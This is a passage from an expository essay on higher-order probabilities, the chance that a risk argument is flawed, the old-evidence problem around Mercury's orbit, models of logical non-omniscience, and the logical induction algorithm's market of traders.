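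None of this requires a new kind of probability. The two reasoners disagreed before they saw any flips, in their ordinary credences about pairs of flips (second row of the table). De Finetti proved that anyone who regards the order of an endless series of flips as irrelevant has credences that match some distribution over biases, whether or not she believes that a "true bias" exists. Kyburg shows more generally that a single joint distribution over both levels can replace second-order probabilities. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl agrees that higher-order probabilities add nothing to the representation of uncertainty. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) describes the modern mathematical view, on which higher-order probabilities are conditional expectations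 derivable from the original model.

So Woodbury was right that the second level is dispensable, but wrong to infer that it serves no purpose. It compactly records how one's credences would change with evidence. For 20 flips, a beta distribution replaces a full table of 1,048,576 credences with two numbers.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes used the same idea for propositions that do not belong to any series of trials, such as the claim that there was once life on Mars. For a proposition A and each number p, Jaynes defined a further proposition A_p, meaning roughly "whatever else you learn, the probability of A is p". The reasoner spreads its credence over these further propositions, and its credence in A is the average value of p. New evidence will barely move that average if the spread is narrow, as with a familiar coin, but a single discovery may move it a long way if the spread is wide, as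 with life on Mars. Jaynes wanted a reasoning machine to be able to forget the details of its past evidence while keeping their effect on its opinions.

A_p has a clear meaning for a coin, because the bias is a physical property that the reasoner could investigate, but it is a strange proposition about a single historical fact. It is hard to see what in the world could make it true that the probability of past life on Mars is 0.3 whatever else one learns, since finding a fossil would change that probability. In such cases, A_p works better as a bookkeeping device than as a hypothesis.

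### An endless hierarchy

Keeping track of a second level of probabilities does not settle how sure to be about that level. *Measuring Uncertainty* avoids the question by treating the first level as objective chance and the second as credence. A credence about a chance does not call for a third level in the way a credence about a credence does. This approach suits coin tosses better than a reasoner's doubts about its own opinions.

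*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) poses a dilemma for a reasoner that assigns probabilities to its probabilities. If the hierarchy stops at a level with exact probabilities, one can ask why those are certain when the ones below were not. If it stops without exact probabilities, the reasoner is left with a range of values and could have accepted a range at the start. A small error at the higher level can also change a decision just as easily as a small error lower down.

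The hierarchy might also never end. David Hume thought that each new doubt would then reduce the original probability until nothing remained. Nicholas Rescher made the milder claim that we could never learn the original probability. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011), in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*, argue that both are mistaken, and a doctor's opinion about pneumonia can illustrate why.

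Let q be the proposition that the patient has pneumonia. Let A1 be the statement that the probability of q is 0.8, A2 the statement that the probability of A1 is 0.8, and so on upwards. Suppose also that whenever one of these statements is false, the one below it has a probability of 0.3. The doctor's credence in q is then

P(q) = 0.8 × P(A1) + 0.3 × (1 − P(A1)) = 0.3 + 0.5 × P(A1)

and P(A1) depends on P(A2) in the same way. Each step up the chain multiplies the influence of the next statement by 0.5. The table gives the doctor's credence in pneumonia for chains of different lengths, first if she is certain that the top statement is true and then if she is certain that it is false.

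| Number of levels | Top statement true | Top statement false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.613 | 0.581 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

By the tenth level, what she thinks of the top statement hardly matters. With infinitely many levels there is no top statement, and her credence is the sum 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 + …, which is exactly 0.6.

*A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2013) describes coin-making machines that would realise such a hierarchy, to show that it contains no hidden contradiction. With the doctor's numbers, one machine makes coins that land heads 80% of the time, and another makes coins that land heads 30% of the time. An assistant fills a bag with coins from both machines, draws one and tosses it. The share of 80% coins in this first bag equals the probability that a coin drawn from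 a second bag lands heads. A second pair of machines supplies the second bag, a third bag determines its mixture in the same way, and so on. One could build the first ten stages, and each extra stage would change the frequency of heads in the assistant's tosses by less than the one before.

Hume's conclusion would follow if every 0.3 were 0. The doctor's credence would then be 0.8 to the power of the number of levels, which is 0.11 at ten levels and approaches zero as more are added. But this assumes that the patient cannot have pneumonia if her assessment is wrong. The convergence also has an exception, because distant levels never lose their influence if the statements at higher and higher levels become almost perfect guides to the ones below quickly enough.

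The proof answers Savage's regress, since an endless hierarchy can be consistent and yield a definite credence. However, that credence depends heavily on the probabilities the doctor assigns for the case where she is wrong. If each 0.3 were 0.1, her credence in pneumonia would settle at 0.33 instead of 0.6. The statement "the probability is 0.8" doesn't determine which figure she should use.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

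The same difficulty arises when people calculate the probability of a disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

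Suppose a report calculates a risk of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 10⁻³ chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 10⁻⁴ if it did. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The reader should therefore put the risk at about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues use 10⁻³ in their example for both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, which gives about 10⁻⁶.

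The report's figure has almost no effect on the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the particle physics laboratory CERN, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Putting 10⁻⁴⁰ into the formula in place of 10⁻⁹ would still give about 10⁻⁷. For a risk of 10%, by contrast, the correction would be too small to notice. The correction raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones, because an unsound argument gives no reason to stay near either extreme.

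Studies of published papers give some evidence about the first added number, the chance of a flaw. One study of biomedical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb neglected reactions of lithium-7 and got 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Or the calculation may contain a mistake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and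 copying.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One influential analysis estimated a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter". The argument took around 30 steps, so even a 10⁻⁴ chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The analysis did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for so long, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe that. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this and corrected the estimate five years after the collider started running.

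Such records help, but they don't settle the chance of error in a new report. Someone still has to decide whether a physics argument resembles biomedical papers, earlier collider reports or hospital drug charts, where about 1 to 2% of doses are wrong. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can lower the chance of error. The later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN gave three arguments, so if black holes did not evaporate as expected, two other arguments for safety would remain.

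The second added number, the risk if the argument is flawed, is much less well supported. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what it should be, so they ask how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, and the chance of a flaw were 10⁻⁴, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume this without an argument. But their formula doesn't show that the risk given a flaw is above 0.15% either, and if a reader put it at 10⁻⁶, the one-in-a-billion estimate would only double.

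When Ord presented the analysis, Mangano objected that "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything", according to the *Reason* magazine article *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord replied that the estimate should apply only to experiments that put humanity's existence at risk. The paper answers the objection better by pointing out that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two risks cancel because neither has a known mechanism. A collider differs because physicists had described specific ways it might cause harm. Mangano's complaint still has force against the 1-in-1,000 figure itself, which is the same for careful and careless arguments until someone examines them.

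Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that readers should ignore the paper and take reports at face value, the risk in their example would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. That is a tenth of their earlier estimate of 10⁻⁶, but still a hundred times the report's 10⁻⁹. They accept that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because that would take another argument at a higher level.

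### The same limits one level up

The coin watcher had a second level from the beginning. It started with credence 1/2 in a bias of 1/3 and 1/2 in a bias of 2/3, which is a probability distribution over probabilities, and that distribution swings back and forth forever. A reasoner that starts from Beta(1, 1) does settle on the right answer for a fair coin, but only because the biases it considers include 1/2.

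Gaifman's averaging rule shows that the point is general. If every probability function that a reasoner considers gives an event a probability of zero, the average is zero too. The doctor who has considered only influenza and pneumonia can be unsure whether the probability of pneumonia should be 0.91, 0.8 or 0.6, and she can be unsure about that uncertainty, but she will still give a third disease a probability of zero. She could reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, as some philosophers propose for reasoners who expect to think of new hypotheses, but she would still have no probability for the blood test result under that hypothesis. Ord's second added number poses the same problem, because it is the probability of a catastrophe in circumstances that nobody has described.

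Logical omniscience also remains a requirement, for the same reason. The reasoner must have a credence of 1 in every theorem, and an average of probabilities can equal 1 only if the reasoner is certain that each of them is 1. The mathematician of 2025 therefore could not use Gaifman's framework to express her doubts about the Riemann hypothesis, because the framework does not allow for an expert who gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.95. Dorst's models don't help her either, since each candidate for the rational credence function is itself coherent.

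The model-uncertainty formula is useful partly because people do not apply it so strictly. Once someone has read a page, whether its arithmetic is correct is a matter of logic, so a coherent reader would assign its correctness a probability of 1 or 0. A reader who allows a 10⁻³ chance of a slip is being sensible, but is using the axioms of probability to combine credences that those axioms forbid.

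## Mercury's orbit: learning what a theory implies

Beliefs about logic can also change beliefs about the world. The best-known example is the orbit of Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement. But astronomers had known for more than half a century that Newton's theory left 45 arcseconds per century unexplained, give or take 5 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In November 1915 Einstein calculated, without any new observations, that his general theory of relativity predicted an extra 43 arcseconds per century. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, recounts that physicists have treated this result as powerful evidence for the theory ever since.

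In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians cannot account for this. Let T be general relativity and M the statement that Mercury's perihelion moves as observed. By 1915 astronomers were certain of M, so P(M) = 1. Supposing that T is true does not make M any less certain, so P(M given T) = 1 as well. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(T given M) = P(T) × P(M given T) / P(M) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

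On this calculation, M has no effect on anyone's credence in general relativity, and evidence that people are already certain of can never support a new theory. But scientists often rely on such evidence. Copernicus used observations made over many centuries, and Newton argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had already published.

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) separates two questions. The first is why M still counts as evidence today, when it no longer raises the confidence of anyone who knows the theory. Garber thinks a Bayesian can answer this by asking how learning M would have changed the confidence of someone who did not know it. The second is how Einstein's confidence rose in 1915. That increase actually happened, so describing what would have happened in other circumstances doesn't explain it.

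Garber's answer is that Einstein learned that T entails M. A logically omniscient reasoner could not have learned this, because it would have known it as soon as it considered T, and its prior for T would already have reflected Mercury's orbit. Similarly, a scientist who designs a theory to fit a known result is not surprised to find that it fits. Howson says that Einstein did not use Mercury in constructing his theory, but *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) cites historians who think he took it into account. Even if he did, he could still have learned that T entails M, because hoping that a theory will give the right figure is different from knowing that it does.

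### Adding the entailment to the list

Garber proposes using Bayesian theory as a pocket calculator for one problem at a time, rather than as the design for a robot that knows all of science. The user enters only the sentences that matter for the problem, which here are T, M and "T entails M". The user knows what they mean, but in the calculator each one is a unit with no internal structure. The calculator therefore allows any combination of true and false, including combinations in which "T entails M" is false. The user can then give that sentence a credence below 1 and still meet the calculator's requirements for coherence.

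Suppose that before doing the calculation, a physicist gives T a credence of 0.1 and "T entails M" a credence of 0.2. Suppose also that her credence in the entailment is 0.6 given that T is true. She then has these four credences:

| | T entails M | T does not entail M |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| T is false | 0.14 | 0.76 |

When she finds that T entails M, she conditionalises on that fact as she would on an observation, and her credence in T rises to 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3. If she had found that T does not entail M, her credence would have fallen to 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05.

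Her credence rises because 0.6 is greater than 0.2. The difference is reasonable because the anomaly is real, and the true theory of gravity is more likely than a false one to account for it. She uses 0.6 rather than 1 because unseen matter near the Sun might be responsible for the anomaly.

Garber adds the rule that anyone certain of both T and "T entails M" must be certain of M. He proves that a reasoner can obey this rule and still be uncertain about almost every sentence of the form "A entails B". But the rule does not require her credence in T to rise when she learns that T entails M, because she is already certain of M and so satisfies the rule whatever her other credences are. If she had put 0.1 in place of 0.6, learning the entailment would have halved her credence in T to 0.05. Howson credits John Earman with a later refinement that guarantees an increase.

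The calculator works only because it leaves out the mathematics, so the physicist has to derive the 43 arcseconds elsewhere and enter the result. Her credences are coherent only if sentences are treated as units with no internal structure. A bookmaker who has done the derivation can exploit her. If her credence that T entails M is 0.2, she will accept $20 for a ticket that obliges her to pay $100 if it does. Because T does entail M, she loses $80 in every logically possible case.

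She must also remain certain of every truth that follows from the way "and", "or" and "not" combine the sentences on her list. Thirty sentences allow more than a billion combinations of true and false. Ellery Eells objected that some of these truths would be far too complicated for anyone to recognise. He also pointed out that she must be certain of a tautology of the form "if U then V", but may doubt that H entails E even when H and E have the same logical form as U and V. Howson calls this "selective blindness". Skipper and Bjerring object that people fail to see what follows from their beliefs because they have limited resources for reasoning, not because they use a restricted language.

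### Explanation, and the orbit itself

Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed a more general version in 2015. They replaced "T entails M" with two statements: that T satisfactorily explains M, and that T's nearest competitor does. Their version does not need M to be certain, and a satisfactory explanation need not be a strict deduction. They proved that learning that T explains M raises the credence in T if four conditions hold. Together, the conditions require T to be more probable in each case where it explains M than in each case where it does not, with a tie allowed in one of the comparisons. The result follows because the average of the higher probabilities must exceed the average of the lower ones. The result is sound, but the harder task is to justify the conditions. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that this solution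 and a similar one by Jan Sprenger are either unsound or poorly motivated.

Howson objects that the new statements bring back the original problem. If a physicist's background knowledge includes the standards for a good explanation, then it already settles whether T meets them, and a coherent physicist must be certain of the answer. His main objection, which also applies to Garber, is that physicists say Mercury's orbit supports general relativity, not that a fact about logic does. Howson accepts that Einstein's discovery probably made him more confident in the theory, but points out that a drug could do the same without being evidence for anything.

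Howson's own solution is to reject P(M) = 1. He asks how probable M is according to each theory, leaving out the knowledge that M is true. General relativity makes M practically certain, while Newton's theory makes it extremely improbable. Many statisticians think this is obvious. Mortera and Thompson give the example of a lottery that John has won. We know that he won, but his win was still very unlikely if the lottery was fair. They report a calculation by William Jefferys and James Berger in which Mercury's orbit favours general relativity over Newton's theory by about 30 to 1. Someone who gave general relativity a credence of 0.1 and Newton's theory the remaining 0.9 would raise their credence in general relativity to about 0.77.

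The solution creates a problem for anyone who thinks that probabilities are degrees of belief. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (Mayo, 2017) describes how the old evidence problem led Howson to abandon that view after defending it for decades. Mayo questions the statisticians' answer because, if a probability measures someone's uncertainty, something they know should have a probability of 1. Jefferys replied in the comments that P(M) means nothing until one says what it is conditional on.

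Howson and the statisticians give a good account of how strongly Mercury's orbit supports the theory. But their calculation uses the probability of M given general relativity, which Einstein did not know before November 1915. Howson describes how an ideal robot might reason "when informed that GR entails M", but a logically omniscient robot would not need informing. He replies that omniscience is no more of a problem for probability than for deductive logic, which also applies to truths nobody has recognised yet. He adds that people can be taught to accept a proof once they see it. These replies defend coherence as a standard, but they don't help someone who has to form an opinion before there is a proof.

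### Counting the cost of thought

Such a person may also have to act. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that the answer is on a note nearby. He should obviously look at it. But standard decision theory treats Watson as already certain of the answer, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

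Hacking's proposal lets a person treat as possible anything not known to be false, so it correctly allows Watson to learn from the note. But it does not even require someone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, to know B. Hacking thought that such a requirement would lead "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". Without it, Watson could read the premises of a simple argument and draw no conclusion.

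The British statistician I. J. Good let probabilities change through thought alone, and called them "evolving" or "dynamic" probabilities. When a reasoner discovers that T entails M, the probability of M given T becomes 1, and the reasoner adjusts its other credences to fit. Garber objects that there are too many ways to do this. Suppose someone gives T a credence of 0.1 and "T and M" a credence of 0.04. After the discovery, the two credences must be equal, but both could be 0.04, 0.1 or 0.3, so the credence in T could fall, stay the same or rise. Good's rule also doesn't help with Mercury. M was already certain, so the probability of M given T was 1 before Einstein did the calculation, and the rule requires no change.

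Good also proposed that weighing a decision should include the time and effort spent thinking about it. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.4 that 8,051 is prime, and can pay $50 for a ticket worth $100 if it is. Buying it now would lose her $10 on average, so she should decline. If she first works out whether the number is prime, she will buy only if it is, and by her present credences this is worth 0.4 × $50 = $20. She should therefore do the arithmetic if she values the time and effort it takes at less than $20. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to stop thinking, though an omniscient reasoner would not need it.

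The rule leads to a regress, because deciding whether to think also takes thought. The woman had to estimate how long the arithmetic would take, and she could have asked whether that estimate was worth making. Elga and Rayo, who cite Barton Lipman's paper "How to decide how to decide how to…", accept that at some point a person must choose without weighing the time and effort that choosing takes. This may do little harm in practice when the stakes are small, but it means that we cannot use Good's rule to justify every step of applying it.

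### Small steps

Elga and Rayo, and also Skipper and Bjerring, show why requiring people to respect only obvious entailments fails as a middle way. If A obviously entails B, a person's credence in B must be at least as high as their credence in A. If B obviously entails C, their credence in C must be at least as high as their credence in B, and so on to the end of any proof. Someone who was certain of the axioms behind Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and who respected each of its small steps, would have to be certain of the hypothesis.

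Skipper and Bjerring respond by limiting what a reasoner can do, instead of what it must already believe. They choose a set of inference rules and the number of times, n, that the reasoner can apply them. The reasoner starts with credences spread over possible and impossible worlds, and the impossible ones can contain any statements, however inconsistent. If B follows from A in at most n steps, a reasoner with a credence of 0.7 in A can reach a credence of at least 0.7 in B. It can also become certain of any logical truth it can prove in n steps. With n = 0 it cannot reason at all, and as n grows without limit it approaches logical omniscience.

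This captures the difference between what follows from someone's beliefs and what they can work out, but it leaves out much of what people learn by thinking. In Skipper and Bjerring's definitions, reasoning adds statements to a world but never removes one, and never changes how probable the world is. This means no credence in an ordinary statement can fall. The woman with the ticket could become certain that 8,051 is not prime while keeping her credence of 0.4 that it is. The model also would not explain Einstein's excitement. Deriving M from T adds M to the worlds where T is true, but those worlds already contained M, and the credence in T stays the same.

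Elga and Rayo instead give one person several sets of credences, each of which is coherent. Their simplest example is a crossword clue that asks for an English word ending in MT. Someone may know how to spell "dreamt" and still be unable to fill in the blanks. Elga and Rayo represent her with a table in which one row gives her credences when the word "dreamt" is on her mind, and another gives her credences when it is not. She acts rationally if she does what is best according to the row for her present situation.

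Thinking then consists of turning one's attention to different things. In another of their examples, someone offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson cannot see this at first and thinks it may well be true. He attends to one small part, sees how the "and" in that part works, and conditionalises every row of his table on what he has seen. He then does the same with the next part. After enough steps, his credence in the whole sentence falls to zero and he refuses the bet. Elga and Rayo treat each choice of what to think about as an action with an expected payoff, much as Good proposed.

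This model comes closest to describing how logical learning happens, since it has separate steps and credences can fall as well as rise. The paper calls it a toy model. It covers only "and", "or" and "not", assumes a perfect memory, and can still demand too much of the reasoner. A poker player who has the sentences "it's an ace" and "it's a heart" in mind must get the probability of "it's an ace or a heart" exactly right. Modelling Einstein's derivation would require a version for differential equations and something like Garber's 0.6 to connect the result to the truth of the theory.

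Because the rows of Watson's table are coherent, Elga and Rayo can leave him uncertain about logic only by including possible worlds where words such as "and" don't work in the usual way. Strictly, he then learns a fact about language. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that this fits the hard cases. A weak chess player who walks into checkmate in two moves knows how every piece moves, and would learn nothing new from having each step explained. The player failed to combine facts they already knew. Schwarz thinks dividing the mind into parts is a promising start, but points out that people can often combine two or three facts and fail with seven or eight, which the models he knows of don't explain.

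None of these accounts gives a reasoner a procedure it could follow. Skipper and Bjerring decline to say which inferences someone should make, arguing that making every inference within reach would fill the mind with trivialities. Elga and Rayo intend their table as an outside observer's description, not something Watson consults. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, discuss an approach that does include a procedure, in which a reasoner knows a statement if its algorithm answers "Yes" when asked about it. But somebody has to supply the algorithm, which returns only a question mark when it cannot decide. Garber's calculator can use a better answer, such as 0.2, but it has no way to produce one. Logical inductors, the algorithms from which Demski took his standard for convergence, compute such numbers for statements that nobody has yet proved.

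## Logical induction: an algorithm with beliefs about theorems and about itself

Someone has to give Garber's calculator a credence, such as 0.2, in the claim that a theory entails an observation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that computes such credences. The algorithm assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal mathematical language and revises them every day, as it has more time to compute.

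Anyone who knows a theorem you don't can make a Dutch book against you. Hacking's solution protects the reasoner only from a bookmaker who knows no more than she does. Garrabrant and colleagues instead limit how much the bookmaker can compute. Their reasoner has to be safe only from betting strategies that a computer can work out reasonably quickly and that would go on winning forever.

### A market in sentences

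The algorithm learns from a theorem prover that runs slowly and never stops. By day n the prover has listed a finite set of sentences, D_n, and it never removes one. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The algorithm tries to predict which sentences the prover will list.

The algorithm's probabilities work as prices. If P_n(φ), the probability of the sentence φ on day n, is 0.75, anyone can buy or sell a share in φ that day for 75 cents. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.

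The buyers and sellers are programs, which Garrabrant and colleagues call traders. On each day n, a trader produces a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices. It must do this in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. The rule must also be continuous, so a tiny change in prices can make only a tiny change in the number of shares traded.

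Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with three sentences. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share |

The trader pays $3.60 for the first sentence and receives $1.13 for the other two, so the order costs $2.47. Before the prover has published anything relevant, the worst case is that 1 + 1 = 2 is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true. The trader would then lose $6.47, because the four shares it bought would be worthless and it would owe $4 on the shares it sold. Once the prover publishes "1 + 1 = 2", the trader is 53 cents ahead if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 ahead if it is false. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat the order every day, and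 even its worst-case profit would grow forever.

By contrast, suppose a trader only sold shares in Goldbach's conjecture, one a day at 98 cents. If the prover had still not settled the conjecture after 1,000 days, the trader might be $980 ahead or $20 behind, and its possible loss would keep growing as it sold more.

The definition of exploitation separates the two cases. Let W be any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. A trader exploits the market if the set of possible values of its holdings,

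{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with D_n },

has a lower limit but no upper limit, where T_i is its trade on day i, including the cash it paid or received. Prices satisfy the **logical induction criterion** if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. A reasoner whose credences satisfy it is a logical inductor.

A trader can profit from inconsistent prices, and help correct them, without any opinion about which sentences are true. Suppose the prover will publish "A or B" but never settle A or B separately. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. After the prover publishes "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining case.

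### How the algorithm sets its prices

To satisfy the criterion, the algorithm has to find prices that none of infinitely many efficient traders can exploit, so it first needs a list of those traders. No program can decide in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops the program when it has used the steps the polynomial allows. A program that has produced no valid rule by then places no order. Every efficient trader appears on this list, and the trader in position k starts trading on day k.

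The algorithm then runs each trader separately with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down any order that could take the trader's total losses beyond its budget in a case the prover has not ruled out. A trader that has made money can stake its winnings too. The algorithm multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds up all the orders, as if a single firm were placing them. The weights shrink so quickly that the firm can never lose more than $2 in total.

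The algorithm must now find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing, even though the firm's orders depend on the prices. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between zero and $1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm trades in a sentence only if it is buying at $1 or selling at zero, and neither can make a profit. To set its probabilities for day n, the algorithm tries one set of fractions after another as prices until it finds a set at which the firm can gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars that day, whichever sentences are true.

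The firm gains less than $1 in total over all the days. If some trader could exploit the market, the firm would also make unlimited profits, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and can lose at most $2 on the rest. So no trader on the list can exploit the market.

The same reasoning limits how much each trader can win. The third trader on the list, with a budget of $4, has a weight of 1/128 in the firm's orders, so its winnings must stay below $3 × 128 = $384. For the hundredth trader, with a budget of $1, the limit is about $7.6 × 10³⁰. The algorithm prevents every trader from winning an unlimited amount, but it can set an enormous number of bad prices before it stops one.

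### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that any reasoner that satisfies the criterion has many other good properties. Most of the proofs show that some efficient trader could exploit a reasoner that lacked the property.

**Its credences settle.** For every sentence φ, the limit

P_∞(φ) = lim P_n(φ) as n → ∞

exists. If a price kept swinging, a trader could profit forever by buying one share low and selling it high, like the bookie who trades with the coin watcher, and would never risk more than the price of one share.

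**The algorithm's beliefs are coherent in the limit.** The limiting assignment, P_∞, gives every theorem a probability of 1 and every refutable sentence a probability of 0. Gödel's theorem rules out computing such an assignment, so the algorithm computes a sequence of incoherent assignments that converge to it.

**It learns patterns before it can check them.** Suppose φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are all theorems, and a program can quickly write each one down. Then

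P_n(φ_n) → 1,

however long the proofs are. Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running it on input n proves that its output on that input is 0, 1 or 2, but may take far more than n days. The inductor nevertheless learns to be nearly certain of this by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

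The inductor may be unable to predict which of the three outputs will appear, but the sum of its probabilities for them must approach 1. More generally, it learns to respect any constraint of this kind that a program can generate quickly, even when it cannot tell which of the sentences are true.

**The inductor falls back on frequencies.** If no efficient method can predict very remote digits of π, the inductor's probability that each new digit it considers is a 7 approaches 10%. Once it has had time to work out a particular digit, its probability for that digit being a 7 goes to 0 or 1.

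The coin watcher would do badly on a similar problem. Suppose it had to predict whether remote digits of π were even, and considered only two hypotheses, that this happens 1/3 of the time and that it happens 2/3 of the time. If the digits behaved like flips of a fair coin, its credences would swing between the two hypotheses forever. A logical inductor's probabilities would approach 1/2, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying whenever the price was below 45 cents, or by selling whenever it was above 55. No trader has to represent the hypothesis that even digits come up half the time.

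**The inductor is calibrated, with exceptions.** In a series of sentences that the prover will eventually prove or disprove, the inductor may give some a probability of about 80% on the day it has to predict them. If the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning close to 80%.

The proportion may fail to settle if the sentences come in clusters. Suppose the first sentence says that a certain remote digit of π is even, the next ten all say that another digit is even, the next hundred say it of a third, and so on. The right probability for each sentence is 50%, but after a large cluster of true ones the inductor will look badly calibrated. The inductor gets a stronger guarantee if it can learn how each prediction turned out before it makes the next one. Its average error then actually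 goes to zero, whereas Dawid's theorem shows only that a forecaster must believe something similar about its own predictions.

**If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1.** If the price instead fell towards zero, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1, but would own more and more shares that might each be worth $1. So a logical inductor that gives such a sentence a probability of zero one day must raise it later, which a Bayesian cannot do by conditioning.

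The inductor therefore does not update by conditionalisation, and its probabilities are not coherent at any particular time. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works for two sentences, φ and ψ. On day 17 it gives ψ a probability of 0.01 but gives "φ and ψ" a probability of 0.12. Dividing the second figure by the first would make the probability of φ given ψ equal to 12, so they cap conditional probabilities at 1. However, conditioning all the inductor's probabilities on a new axiom does produce a logical inductor for the larger set of axioms.

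### Beliefs about its own beliefs

Some of the sentences in the market are about the market itself. A formal language that can describe computer programs can describe this algorithm, so the inductor has probabilities for sentences such as "the price of φ on day n is above 70 cents". For any series of such sentences that a program can write down quickly, the inductor becomes nearly certain which are true and which are false. It may make mistakes when the price is very close to the figure in the sentence, but the margin within which this can happen shrinks to zero.

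Sentences about the algorithm's own prices can produce a version of the liar paradox. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is 60 cents, χ is true and its shares are worth $1, but if the price is 90 cents, χ is false and they are worth nothing. The algorithm would have no stable price to choose if a trader could buy whenever the price was below 80 cents and sell otherwise.

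The rule that orders must be continuous prevents this. A trader can buy a lot of χ at 70 cents and sell a lot at 90 cents, but its orders must change gradually in between, so at some price it neither buys nor sells. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the inductor's probabilities approach 80%. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and to such a trader it looks 80% likely to fall just below.

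Someone who knew the exact prices could do better by picking out the days when the price was 80 cents or more, since the sentence was false on every such day. This doesn't contradict the calibration theorem, which covers only checks that depend continuously on the prices.

An earlier proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), avoids the paradox in a similar way. They looked for a coherent assignment of probabilities P that would know its own values. Their reflection principle requires that, for any sentence φ and any fractions a and b,

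if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

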